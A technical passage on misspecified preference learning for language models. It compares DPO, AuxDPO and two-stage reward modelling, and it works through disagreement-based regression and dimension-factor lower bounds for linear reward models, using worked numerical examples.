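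The policy class can be too small even when the reward is simple. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability π_β gives each token depends on the rewards of every completion that could follow it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives the term that accounts for these rewards, which is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r*/β) over completions sampled from π_ref. The policy therefore has to encode both the reward and the reference model's distribution over completions, while a reward model only has to score finished text. The paper concludes that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size.

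### A projection weighted by comparison counts

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO converges to in this case. With unlimited honest labels, it selects the policy that minimizes

Σ n(x, a, b) · KL( p*(a beats b) ‖ p_θ(a beats b) ),

where n(x, a, b) is the number of comparisons of a with b, p* is the true label probability and p_θ is the policy's prediction. This is the same weighted fit to which maximum likelihood converges in any misspecified reward class. The counts stop mattering only if the class contains π_β, because all the divergences can then be zero at once.

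A separate reward model can avoid this problem, depending on which class is too small. Shi and colleagues compare DPO with the two-stage learner, assuming unlimited data. If the reward class contains r* but the policy class lacks π_β, the two-stage learner recovers r* and then finds the best policy in its class, while DPO can do strictly worse. If the policy class contains π_β but the reward class lacks r*, DPO finds π_β and the two-stage learner may not. If the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, both methods return the same policy.

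### Three responses and one parameter

In the earlier example, the short, medium and long answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 1 and −1. Suppose π_ref is uniform and the policy class consists of the log-linear policies π_θ ∝ exp(θ · length). The implicit reward is then βθ · length plus a constant. The optimal regularized policy gives the medium answer the highest probability, but no policy in this class gives it more than a third, because θ can only shift probability towards longer or shorter answers.

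Suppose people compare only the short answer with the medium one. DPO fits these labels perfectly by setting βθ = 1. At β = 1, the policy gives the short, medium and long answers probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, so the worst answer, the long one, is the most likely. The expected reward falls from 0 under π_ref to −0.42. A smaller β lowers the reward further, because the labels fix the product βθ and halving β doubles θ. The expected reward is −0.75 at β = 0.5 and approaches −1 as β goes to zero.

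These data contain no information about the long answer, so a flexible reward model would also have to guess its reward. Once the data include all three pairs, missing data can no longer explain DPO's error. The table gives the DPO solution at β = 1 with unlimited labels.

| Short–medium | Medium–long | Short–long | θ | Probabilities (short, medium, long) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
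| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | −0.42 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.16, 0.30, 0.54 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 | 0.24, 0.32, 0.44 | −0.12 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.43 | 0.48, 0.31, 0.21 | 0.11 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, the long answer gets the most weight whenever short–medium pairs make up more than about 65% of the data. In the second and third rows, a flexible reward model would learn all three rewards exactly. A two-stage learner would then choose θ = −0.33 at β = 1, which gives an expected reward of 0.09. As β shrinks, its expected reward rises to 0.155, the maximum for this policy class, while DPO's falls to −1.

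Coverage coefficients do not detect this error. The maximum density ratio is at most 3 for every policy because π_ref is uniform over three answers. Feature coverage also looks adequate. The mean squared difference in length between compared answers is at least 1 in every row, and no two answers have a squared difference above 4, so the relative condition number κ is at most 4 when computed over the compared pairs. But κ measures how well the data determine the slope of a linear reward, and the error here comes from the nonlinear part of the reward.

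Gopalan and colleagues also give an example in which DPO lowers the expected reward even though the policy class can favour the best response. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the policy gives the three responses weights e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so any negative θ favours the second response, which is the best. With 50 comparisons of the first response with the third and five of each other pair, DPO at the population level gives θ = 0.40. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 21%, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, θ is −0.43 and the expected reward rises to 1.17. Earlier work had argued that DPO needs a bounded density ratio for every policy, a condition called all-policy coverage. This example satisfies that condition with a bound of 3, so the condition is not sufficient.

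Balancing the pairs does not always fix this. In the same problem, suppose the reference policy has θ = 2, which puts 87% of the probability on the second-best response, and the three pairs are still equally common. At β = 1, DPO lowers θ to 1.57 and the expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87, because most of the probability that leaves the second-best response goes to the worst one.

Shi and colleagues construct a problem where DPO never leaves the reference policy. Two good responses have reward 1, and a bad one has reward 0. The bad response's features are the average of the other two. With a uniform reference policy and pairs drawn from it, the best linear fit gives all three responses the same score, so DPO stays at the uniform policy for every β, with an expected reward of 2/3. A two-stage learner that knows the rewards can concentrate on one of the good responses, and at β = 0.1 its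 expected reward exceeds 0.999. They also prove that, on some problems, drawing new comparisons from variants of the current policy does not eliminate the gap between DPO and the two-stage learner.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, are more optimistic about small β. They study linear rewards and log-linear policies. When the reward class has maximum misspecification error ε_max, their regret bound for the two-stage method contains a permanent term 2ε_max. For DPO, the corresponding term is the smaller of 2ε_max and a constant times

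β · KL(π_fit‖π_β),

where π_fit is the best log-linear regularized policy. They propose lowering β like 1/√n, which removes this term as n grows if the KL divergence stays bounded. In the length example it does not. As β shrinks, π_β puts almost everything on the medium answer while π_fit keeps two thirds on the short one, and the product tends to 0.85. Nika and colleagues also assume that an optimal regularized policy is log-linear. Their result therefore supports DPO when the reward class is too small, but not when the policy class is.

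### The auxiliary-variable correction

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that aims for the two-stage solution without training a reward model. It relies on an approximation for large β, where the policy stays close to π_ref. Let θ₀ be the parameters of π_ref, and let g(x, a) be the gradient of log π_θ(a|x) with respect to θ at θ₀. The best regularized policy in the class then has parameters of approximately

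θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · E_ref(r* · g), with F = E_ref(g gᵀ).

Apart from the factor 1/β, the second term is an ordinary least-squares regression of the true reward on g. So the two-stage learner also projects the reward onto what its policy class can express, but the projection is weighted by π_ref and does not depend on the comparison counts. Adding any function δ(x, a) with E_ref(δ · g) = 0 to the reward leaves this solution unchanged.

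AuxDPO adds such a δ to the implicit reward in the DPO loss and minimizes over θ and δ together. To first order, r_θ + δ can equal any reward function, so fitting some pairs better no longer requires fitting others worse. After training, the learner keeps θ and discards δ.

In the length example, g is −1, 0 and 1 for the short, medium and long answers. The condition on δ makes it equal for short and long, so δ acts as a bonus for the medium answer. The true rewards then decompose in only one way, into a slope of −0.5 per unit of length and a bonus of 1.5 for medium. AuxDPO therefore sets θ = −0.5/β in every row of the table except the first. At β = 1 this gives an expected reward of 0.12, including in the 90% row, where plain DPO gets −0.24. In their own example, Gopalan and colleagues likewise get θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.20 under both sets of counts.

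A theorem about AuxDPO shows that, for any tolerance, the population loss has its minimum at the two-stage solution, up to an error of that order, once β is large enough. A large β also keeps every solution near π_ref, so the theorem is mainly about the direction of a small step. At β = 10 with 90% short–medium pairs, AuxDPO raises the expected reward in the length example to 0.016, while DPO lowers it to −0.021.

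### What the correction does not cure

Missing comparisons remain a problem because the proof requires the fitted label probabilities to match the true ones on every pair. If people compare only the short and medium answers, the labels determine just the reward difference between those two. Any slope, even one that favours the long answer, can then fit the labels perfectly with a suitable bonus for the medium answer. The loss determines θ only if comparisons link all responses to a prompt, directly or through a chain.

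The guarantee also does not extend to small β. In the problem of Shi and colleagues with two good responses, the true reward satisfies the condition on δ, so the offset absorbs the whole reward and AuxDPO stays at the uniform policy, as DPO does. A two-stage learner with a small β would do far better. In the length example, AuxDPO moves all probability to the short answer as β goes to zero, which gives an expected reward of 0 when 0.155 is attainable.

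Even a perfect correction would only find the best policy in the class. In the length example, that policy still has a regret of about 0.85 against always giving the medium answer, and only a richer policy class can reduce it. The offsets also fit whatever preference probabilities are in the labeled data, so they reproduce label corruption instead of removing it. Correcting for random flips requires a different change to the loss.

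### From the theorem to language models

With finite data, Gopalan and colleagues give each response in each comparison its own offset, so n comparisons have 2n offsets. If the model has few trainable parameters, the offsets may be able to fit every label, including the noise. If it has more parameters than offsets, the condition on δ will usually allow only δ = 0, which is plain DPO. For large models, the implementation therefore replaces the condition with a penalty on each batch and keeps δ away from zero, but the theorem does not cover this version.

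The tests used three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B) and two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2, which has pairs of better and worse responses. Gopalan and colleagues trained each model either on 80% of the benchmark itself or on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset. They measured how often the model scored the better response higher than the worse one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations, though IPO, another variant of DPO, beat both in one. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 32% relative to the base model with AuxDPO and by 14% with DPO. For Qwen3 0.6B, it rose by 18% with AuxDPO and fell by 8% with DPO.

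Gopalan and colleagues also scored Llama 3.1 8B's generated answers on MMLU-Pro. The base model got 25.4% right. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

None of these tests measures how far the true reward lies from the policy class, so the gains could have other causes, such as the offsets acting as a regularizer. The best evidence for the proposed explanation comes from runs that restricted the policy class, for example by training only the last block or a small adapter. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO in these runs. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-2 Large and a second model that served as the true reward. When they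 froze the first half of the policy's blocks, two-stage training with that reward outperformed online DPO.

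## Disagreement-based regression: avoiding amplification when the error is small everywhere

The lower bound of Lee and colleagues shows that the factor √C is unavoidable when only the average error is small, but it does not apply under the stronger assumption that the maximum error ε_max is small. Amortila and colleagues prove that, in ordinary regression, a learner can use this assumption to remove the coverage factor from the part of its error that remains even with unlimited data. Neither least squares nor maximum likelihood on comparisons achieves this.

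### How least squares selects the wrong function

In this regression setting, each point x has a noisy label y with mean f*(x). For a reward model, x is a prompt-response pair. The learner has no information about the test distribution except that its maximum density ratio is at most C.

Suppose f* is 0.5 everywhere, labels are 0 or 1, and the class contains two functions. The flat function is 0.55 everywhere, so ε_max = 0.05. The spiked function equals f* on 99% of the data and is 0.49 too high on the remaining 1%. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.49² = 0.0024, against 0.0025 for the flat function, so least squares selects the spiked function once there is enough data. A test distribution confined to the 1% has C = 100, and the spiked function's root-mean-square error there is 0.49, compared with 0.05 for the flat function. As the height of the spike approaches 0.5, the squared test error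 approaches C · ε_max² = 0.25. Amortila and colleagues prove that the same can happen for all C and ε_max with √C · ε_max ≤ 1/2, so a better analysis of least squares could not remove the factor C from its bound.

Maximum likelihood on comparisons has the same problem. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, the spiked reward model overrates ten bad responses by 0.5, and the flat one is off by 0.05 on every response, half upwards and half downwards. Relative to the truth, the spiked model raises the average log-loss by 0.00060 and the flat one by 0.00062. With unlimited comparisons, maximum likelihood therefore selects the spiked model, and a greedy policy then has a regret of 0.45 against the ordinary responses, compared with zero under the flat model.

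Some obvious repairs fail. The star algorithm, which fits a mixture of two candidates, gives each function half the weight when the spike has height 0.5, and the root test error is still 0.275. Minimizing the largest deviation between predictions and labels fails when labels are noisy, as preference labels are. If labels equal 1 with probability 1/4 and the candidates predict 1/4 and 1/2, a single label of 1 gives the correct candidate a deviation of 3/4 and the wrong one a deviation of 1/2. Reweighting the data to match the test distribution would work if the learner knew that distribution, but in preference learning the test distribution comes from the optimized policy, which depends on the fitted reward.

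The amount of amplification also depends on the class. For linear classes, Maran and Szepesvári's *Beyond Least Squares* bounds the ratio of the least-squares fit's largest error to ε_max using the Lebesgue constant Λ, the largest value the fit can reach when the target stays between −1 and 1. With unlimited data, the ratio is at most 1 + Λ, and for some targets it is nearly Λ − 1 or more. For data spread uniformly over an interval, the paper reports that Λ stays bounded for splines and wavelets, grows at most like log d for d Fourier functions, and grows in proportion to d for polynomials. Standard ridge regularization does not help. For kernel ridge regression, which can use infinitely many features, *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) proves that amplification is only logarithmic for some kernels. Least squares can therefore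 be safe for a reward class built from localized features, but it has no such guarantee for an arbitrary class.

### Comparing candidates only where they disagree

The spiked function wins under least squares because it is slightly better on 99% of the data, which outweighs its large errors on the rest. Disagreement-based regression removes this advantage by ignoring points where two candidates make similar predictions. For candidates f and g and a threshold τ, it computes

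L̂(f; g) = (1/n) · Σ [ (f(x_i) − y_i)² − (g(x_i) − y_i)² ],

where the sum includes only points with |f(x_i) − g(x_i)| ≥ τ. A positive value means that f predicts the labels worse than g where they disagree. The learner calculates the largest L̂(f; g) over all rivals g and selects the f for which this worst result is smallest. It subtracts the rival's squared error because each pair of candidates has its own set of disagreement points, and some sets have noisier labels than others.

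With τ = 0.15 in the example, the filter drops the 99% of the data where the two functions differ by only 0.05. On the remaining 1% they differ by 0.44, and the expected squared error of the spiked function is higher by 0.49² − 0.05² = 0.238. Averaged over all points, the spiked function scores 0.0024 against the flat one, and the reverse comparison gives −0.0024. Every candidate scores 0 against itself, so the worst score is 0 for the flat function and 0.0024 for the spiked one, and the learner selects the flat one. With 2,000 labels this happens about 99% of the time, while least squares selects the spiked function slightly more than half the time.

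The threshold τ must be neither too small nor too large. At τ = 0, the filter keeps every point and the method reduces to ordinary least squares. Above τ = 0.44, the filter drops every point, so the candidates tie. The theory requires τ to be at least 3ε_max.

A min-max comparison of candidates would not be enough without the filter. Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, study an estimator that checks, for each pair of candidates f and g, whether the labels tend to lie on g's side of f. They prove that its average absolute error is at most three times the best in the class, plus a statistical term, and that no learner restricted to the class can guarantee a smaller factor. Squared loss and log loss guarantee no constant factor, because either can select a function with an error of ½√ε₁ when the best average error is ε₁. But these results concern accuracy on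 the data distribution. In the example, the spiked function has an average absolute error of 0.005 and the flat one 0.05, so sign betting selects the spiked function.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the class F is finite and contains a function f_u within ε_max of f* at every point. Let τ ≥ 3ε_max. Theorem 2.1 of Amortila and colleagues guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the selected function f̂ satisfies

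E_data( 1{|f̂ − f*| ≥ τ + ε_max} · ((f̂ − f*)² − ε_max²) ) ≤ B, with B = 160 · log(2|F|/δ)/(3n).

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, so the theorem restricts only large errors. The theorem's formal assumptions allow values between −1 and 1, but its proof gives the constant 160/3 only for values between 0 and 1, which covers probabilities.

The proof starts from the points where a candidate f differs from f_u by at least 3ε_max. At these points f_u has an error of at most ε_max, so f has an error of at least 2ε_max, at least twice that of f_u. Let L(f; g) be the expected value of L̂(f; g). Then L(f; f_u) is never negative, so in expectation no candidate beats f_u where the two disagree.

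The next step bounds the sampling noise. Because f has at least twice the error of f_u on these points, the variance of each term in L̂(f; f_u) is at most 12 · L(f; f_u). Bernstein's inequality, a concentration bound that improves as the variance falls, then gives for all f at once

L(f; f_u) ≤ 2 · L̂(f; f_u) + B/2.

In the analysis of least squares, the variance bound contains an extra term proportional to ε_max², which does not vanish as n grows.

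Since L(f_u; f) = −L(f; f_u), the same inequality shows that max_f L̂(f_u; f) ≤ B/4. The learner chose f̂ to minimize this maximum, so L̂(f̂; f_u) is also at most B/4, and therefore L(f̂; f_u) ≤ B. Wherever f̂ has an error of at least τ + ε_max, it differs from f_u by at least τ. The filter keeps these points, and the theorem follows.

To bound the test error, set τ = 3ε_max. Points with errors below 4ε_max contribute at most 16ε_max². On the other points, the squared error is ε_max² plus an excess, and the change of measure multiplies only the excess by C. Hence

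squared test error ≤ 17ε_max² + C · B.

The coverage factor now multiplies only the statistical term. The share of the data on which f̂ is wrong by 4ε_max or more is at most B/(15ε_max²), which also goes to zero as n grows. Under least squares, the spiked function's error stays at 0.49 on 1% of the data regardless of n.

### What the constants give in the example

With ε_max = 0.05, the permanent term is 17 × 0.0025 = 0.0425, which gives a root error of 0.21. This is less than half the 0.49 of least squares, but four times the error of the flat function that the method selects. In general, the guarantee improves on the least-squares limit of C · ε_max² only when C exceeds 17.

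The statistical constant is looser still. With two candidates and δ = 0.05, C · B is about 23,400/n, so the bound falls below 0.25 only after about 113,000 labels, although 2,000 are enough in this example. Amortila and colleagues can lower the factor from 17 to 10 by setting τ = 2ε_max, but the statistical term then shrinks as C/√n instead of C/n. They leave the best possible factor as an open question.

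### Offline reinforcement learning and the choice of coverage measure

Amortila and colleagues also apply the filter to tasks with many steps. The data are states, actions, numerical rewards and next states, with no human comparisons. The learner fits a value function that discounts later rewards by a factor γ < 1 per step. Each regression label is the observed reward plus γ times the predicted value of the best next action.

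They assume that some value function in the class equals the mean of its own labels to within ε_max everywhere, and that for every other member the class contains a function equally close to the mean of that member's labels. Let C bound the density ratio for every policy that the class can produce, which is a form of all-policy coverage. Adding the filter to an existing min-max algorithm gives a regret of at most order

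ε_max/(1 − γ) + (1/(1 − γ)) · √(C · log(|F|/δ)/n).

Without the filter, the best-known bound for that algorithm has ε_max · √C in place of ε_max. For γ = 0.99, ε_max = 0.001 and C = 100, the filter reduces the permanent term in the bound from 1 to 0.1, ignoring constants. The total discounted reward is at most 100.

The result depends on the measure of coverage. Many analyses assume only that the transfer coefficient, C_tr, is bounded. C_tr is defined using the difference between each value function f and the class's best approximation to the mean of f's labels. It is the largest ratio, over all f and all policies, of the mean squared difference under the policy to the mean squared difference under the data. C_tr never exceeds the density ratio. For linear classes, it compares feature covariances, much like the relative condition number κ.

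Under this weaker condition, amplification is unavoidable. Amortila and colleagues note that earlier lower bounds for linear function approximation extend to this setting, giving an error of order ε_max · √C_tr that remains however much data is collected. A policy with a small transfer coefficient may visit states that are absent from the data. The learner can extrapolate to those states only by relying on the assumed form of the value function, and the true function may differ from that form in ways the data cannot reveal. A bounded density ratio rules this out because any point that a policy visits often must also appear in the data, and a concentrated error there can be detected with enough labels.

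A learner could also avoid amplification under a bounded density ratio by estimating every state separately, but the amount of data would then grow with the number of states. In the bound above, the amount of data depends only on C, γ and the logarithm of the size of the class. Amortila and colleagues prove a similar separation for online learning. For linear reward models, this separation means that a small κ lowers the statistical term but does not limit the effect of misspecification, which can grow with the number of features.

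### From regression to comparisons

Amortila and colleagues do not study comparisons, so the extension below is a new derivation based on their proof, not a published theorem. A point is now a prompt with two responses, a and b, both drawn from π_ref, and the label is 1 if a wins. The target p* is the true Bradley-Terry probability that a wins, and each candidate reward gives its own prediction of this probability.

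As before, let r_u be a reward in the class within ε_max of r*, up to a function of the prompt. Its reward differences then err by at most 2ε_max. Since the slope of σ is at most 1/4, the probabilities r_u predicts are within ε_max/2 of p* on every pair, and Theorem 2.1 applies directly to the class of predicted probabilities. Huber label corruption at rate α is another small error everywhere, since it moves each label probability by at most α. If the class contains the true reward, the theorem gives the usual rate for maximum likelihood. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) states for general preference models that the squared probability errors, summed over the compared pairs, are at most log(N/δ), where N is the number of candidates.

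Regret depends on rewards, so the learner must also invert σ. Let s again be the slope of σ at the largest possible reward difference. A probability error of e can correspond to a reward error of up to e/s. The factor 1/s is about 5 when rewards range over an interval of length 1, 22 for length 3 and 150 for length 5. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same factor to measure how nonlinear the link is. With τ = 1.5ε_max, the filter tolerates probability errors of up to 2ε_max. At ε_max = 0.05, this means it tolerates reward errors of up to 0.5, 2.2 and 15 for the three ranges. In the permanent term, a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range has replaced the coverage factor.

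Filtering on reward differences instead of probabilities removes this factor too. The new filter keeps a pair of responses if the two candidates' reward differences are at least τ apart, while the loss still uses probabilities. This works because the slope of σ changes by at most a factor of e^u over a distance u. Around any given pair, small reward errors are therefore almost proportional to probability errors, even where σ is nearly flat. The proof only needs every candidate to have at least twice the probability error of r_u on the pairs that the filter keeps, and this holds if

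1 − e^(−(τ − 2ε_max)) ≥ 2 · (e^(2ε_max) − 1).

For ε_max = 0.05 the smallest such τ is about 0.34, and for small errors it approaches 6ε_max. The rest of the proof is the same as before. As n grows, errors in reward differences above τ + 2ε_max (here 0.44) become rare under the data, and the factor 1/s remains only in the statistical term.

In the example with 1,000 responses, the spiked and flat reward models disagree by more than 0.34 only on the 2% of pairs that contain exactly one of the ten bad responses. The spiked model is worse at predicting the labels on those pairs, so the learner selects the flat model and has no regret. About 14,000 comparisons are enough for the expected margin to be two standard errors above zero.

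### Adding pessimism

A greedy policy based on the selected reward still needs all-policy coverage to bound its statistical term. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a uniform bound on the density ratio of all candidate policies as standard in RLHF theory. Pessimism can weaken this requirement to coverage of the comparator, but this derivation also goes beyond the published results.

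Instead of selecting one reward, the learner keeps every candidate whose worst result on the data is at most B/4, a set that Amortila and colleagues use for another purpose. With high probability this set contains r_u, and all its members satisfy the bound on large errors. The learner then applies pessimism to this set. As in the earlier bound, the learned policy's worst-case value exceeds its true value by at most 2ε_max because the set contains r_u. For the comparator, the worst-case value falls short of the true value by at most τ + 2ε_max plus a statistical term. Together,

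regret ≤ τ + 4ε_max + (1/s) · √(4 · C^π* · B/3),

where C^π* is the comparator's averaged density ratio.

The permanent part is about 10ε_max for small errors and 0.54 at ε_max = 0.05, regardless of coverage or reward range. Coverage does not multiply ε_max here because the filtered set, unlike the likelihood-based set discussed earlier, excludes candidates such as the spiked model once there is enough data.

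But if rewards range from 0 to 1, a regret guarantee of 0.54 is weak, and the statistical constant is far too large for practical use. With two candidates, C^π* = 100 and δ = 0.05, it would take about 80 million comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1. The bound is mainly useful for showing how regret scales with coverage.

### Unknown error and computation

The threshold depends on ε_max, which the learner usually does not know. For regression, Amortila and colleagues solve this by running the method at thresholds 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, down to a level set by the sampling error. At each threshold, the learner keeps the candidates whose worst result is close to zero. It continues as long as at least one candidate has passed at every threshold so far, then returns any such candidate.

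The guarantee is essentially the same as if the learner had known the smallest power of two that is at least 3ε_max. In the regression example, 3ε_max is 0.15 and that power of two is 0.25, which raises the permanent bound on the root error from 0.21 to 0.30.

This is compatible with the earlier observation that offline data cannot put an upper limit on ε_max. The learner obtains a function whose error is small if ε_max is small, but no estimate of how small either is. The adaptive procedure also does not carry over directly to the pessimistic version, whose argument requires r_u to be in the set. The procedure may stop at a threshold below 3ε_max, where r_u may not pass. A pessimistic learner would therefore still need an upper bound on ε_max from outside the data.

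Computation is a greater obstacle. The filter switches abruptly between keeping and dropping a point as the candidates change, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex. Amortila and colleagues consider the method intractable as written and leave infinite classes and experiments to future work. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves computational hardness results for misspecified autoregressive linear models. Fitting misspecified generalized linear models, which include linear Bradley-Terry rewards, is a special case of that problem with one step and two actions. These hardness results use a different error measure and do not settle whether an efficient version of disagreement-based regression exists. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a main open problem of offline reinforcement learning the proof of sharp bounds,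 with tractable algorithms, on the combined effect of coverage, estimation and approximation error.

The computation is easy for a short list of candidates. Choosing among 20 trained reward models requires 190 pairwise contests, each a single pass over the held-out comparisons. Li and colleagues tested their own pairwise estimator on this kind of model selection, including selection among language models. For the list of 20, the assumption about ε_max requires at least one model to be accurate on every response that the final policy might produce.

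## Linear reward models with a uniform error: the dimension factor

Disagreement-based regression removes the coverage factor only if the data contain every response that the learned policy might use. A linear reward model can also score responses that are missing from the data. If the reward is exactly linear in d features, d noise-free observations with linearly independent feature vectors determine the reward of every response. If the linear model is only accurate to within ε_max, this extrapolation can multiply the error by about √d. A learner may have to examine a very large number of responses to avoid this factor.

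### One good response among many nearly orthogonal ones

The construction behind this result comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), in which a learner walks down a binary tree with a reward at a single leaf. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) and *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) reduce the tree to one choice among k responses. One response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The learner tries responses one at a time and sees their true rewards without noise, so without further information it needs (k + 1)/2 tries on average to find the one with reward 1.

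Suppose each response has a feature vector of length 1, and the inner product of any two different vectors lies between −ε and ε. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such vectors exist if d ≥ 8 log(k)/ε². Let a_i be the vector of the good response, and let the weights be θ = a_i. The linear model then predicts ⟨a_i, a_i⟩ = 1 for the good response and a value between −ε and ε for every other one. Its error is therefore at most ε on every response, whichever response is the good one.

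The features nevertheless do not help the learner find the good response. If the reward were exactly linear, response j would have reward ⟨a_j, a_i⟩, and the learner could compute a_i from d such values. The misspecification replaces all of these values with 0, so every observation is the same until the learner tries the good response, which still takes (k + 1)/2 tries on average.

Lattimore and colleagues rescale the rewards to show how the difficulty depends on the target. For some sets of features, a learner that guarantees regret below δ needs at least

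½ · exp( ((d − 1)/8) · (ε_max/δ)² )

observations on average in the worst case. With 4,096 features, the width of the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a guarantee of 5ε_max can require about 390 million observations. The bound becomes trivial once δ reaches ε_max√d, which is 64ε_max here.

For d = 100, the formula gives a weak lower bound of only 11 observations for a guarantee of 2ε_max. Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes, give a stronger result because they yield an explicit set of 2,112 unit vectors in 64 dimensions whose pairwise inner products are all 0 or ±1/8. With the other 36 features set to 0, ε_max is at most 1/8. Missing the good response therefore causes regret of at least 8ε_max, and finding it takes about 1,056 tries on average.

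Random unit vectors usually satisfy the condition, and Du and colleagues conclude that almost all feature maps make their tree problem hard. Van Roy and Dong point out that someone who knows nothing about the reward can produce features with error ε once ε√d reaches √(8 log k), so an accurate fit at that level is no evidence that the features are informative. When ε√d is small, uninformative features could not be this accurate, and learning is efficient. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a target regret of 1/4, ε√d ≤ 1/100 is small enough.

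### A well-spread design limits the factor to √d

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that a learner never has to lose much more than this, if it can choose which responses to observe. Let ρ be the share of observations that each response receives, and let G = Σ ρ(a)aaᵀ. Write the true reward as r*(a) = ⟨θ, a⟩ + Δ(a), where |Δ(a)| ≤ ε_max. The weighted least-squares fit θ̂ then satisfies

θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(a)Δ(a)a.

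For any response b, observed or not, this gives

|⟨b, θ̂ − θ⟩| ≤ ε_max · Σ ρ(a)|bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε_max · √(Σ ρ(a)(bᵀG⁻¹a)²) = ε_max · √(bᵀG⁻¹b).

The coefficient bᵀG⁻¹b is the square of the coverage norm that pessimistic maximum likelihood penalizes. Its average over the observed responses is always exactly d, so its maximum is at least d for every choice of ρ. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960 shows that some design attains this minimum, with bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ d for every response. The fitted reward is then wrong by at most ε_max(1 + √d) anywhere, and the response with the highest fitted reward has

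regret ≤ 2ε_max(1 + √d).

For d = 100, the regret bound is 22ε_max with the optimal design, which may need as many as d(d + 1)/2 = 5,050 different responses. A smaller design with about 630 responses doubles the coefficient to 2d and raises the bound to 30ε_max. The Kerdock example shows that no learner limited to 630 observations can guarantee regret below 8ε_max on every problem with 100 features.

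In that example, observing all 2,112 responses equally often is an optimal design for the 64 active features. Least squares then predicts 1/33 for the good response, while the weights θ = a_i predict 1. The gap of 0.97 is close to the calculated limit of ε_max√d = 1 for an error of 1/8. The fit still ranks the good response first, but by less than 0.03, which label noise can easily hide.

The dimension factor does not appear in ordinary prediction. Lattimore and colleagues note that if new responses come from the same distribution as the data, the mean squared error of least squares is of order d/n + ε_max², with no d multiplying the second term. This guarantee no longer applies once policy optimization changes the distribution of responses.

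The factor also depends on the features. For a budget of q observations, Lattimore and colleagues define λ_q as the largest value that a linear function can reach on any response while staying between −1 and 1 on q responses, chosen to make that largest value as small as possible. The smallest error a learner can guarantee for every response is between ε_max(1 + λ_q) and ε_max(1 + 2λ_q). In the earlier example of 1,000 responses with one feature evenly spaced from 0 to 1, observing only the response at 1 gives λ₁ = 1, so the error is at most about 3ε_max.

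### Comparisons and feature differences

The lower bound carries over directly to preference data, where the linear model acts on the difference z = a − b between the features of two responses. In the Kerdock example, the label of any comparison without the good response is a fair coin flip. If π_ref is uniform over the 2,112 responses, 62% of datasets with 500 comparisons lack the good response, and their labels contain no information about which response it is.

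The upper bound also carries over, by a short derivation. A reward difference differs from ⟨θ, z⟩ by at most 2ε_max. Suppose the learner chooses an optimal design over the vectors z and has each chosen pair labelled often enough to recover the reward difference from the vote share. The calculation above then bounds the error of every fitted difference by 2ε_max(1 + √d). The response with the highest fitted reward has a fitted reward at least as high as that of the truly best response, so its regret is at most this bound. Taking differences doubles the misspecification, but the proof now uses the error of one fitted difference instead of the errors of two fitted rewards.

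An offline learner cannot choose the pairs, so the policy that produced the data determines G. If that policy covers a comparison poorly, zᵀG⁻¹z can be far larger than d, and √(zᵀG⁻¹z) then replaces √d in the bound.

### Why bounded density ratios offer an escape

This lower bound is compatible with disagreement-based regression, whose permanent error is a constant times ε_max, because the two results measure coverage differently. Under the uniform policy over the 2,112 responses, bᵀG⁻¹b equals 64 for every response, and no other policy has a smaller maximum. But a policy that always gives the good response has a density ratio of 2,112 relative to the uniform policy.

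Disagreement-based regression multiplies its statistical term by the density ratio, so its guarantee is informative only when n is well above 2,112. By then the good response has appeared in the data many times, and the learner has in effect examined every response, which is the case the lower bound excludes. With a few hundred comparisons, the features look well covered, but the density-ratio bound is still uninformative. Amortila and colleagues use the lower bounds from these three papers to separate the density ratio from the transfer coefficient.

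A language model has far too many possible responses to examine, so a bounded density ratio is realistic only for policies that stay close to π_ref. The √d factor remains relevant for policies that move further away.

### Collecting new data

New data alone do not remove the term, because the lower bound already covers learners that choose every observation in the light of earlier ones. Lattimore and colleagues also bound the total regret over n rounds in which the learner earns the reward of each response it tries. For some features and some true reward, it is at least

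ε_max · min(n, (k − 1)/2) · √((d − 1)/(8 log k)).

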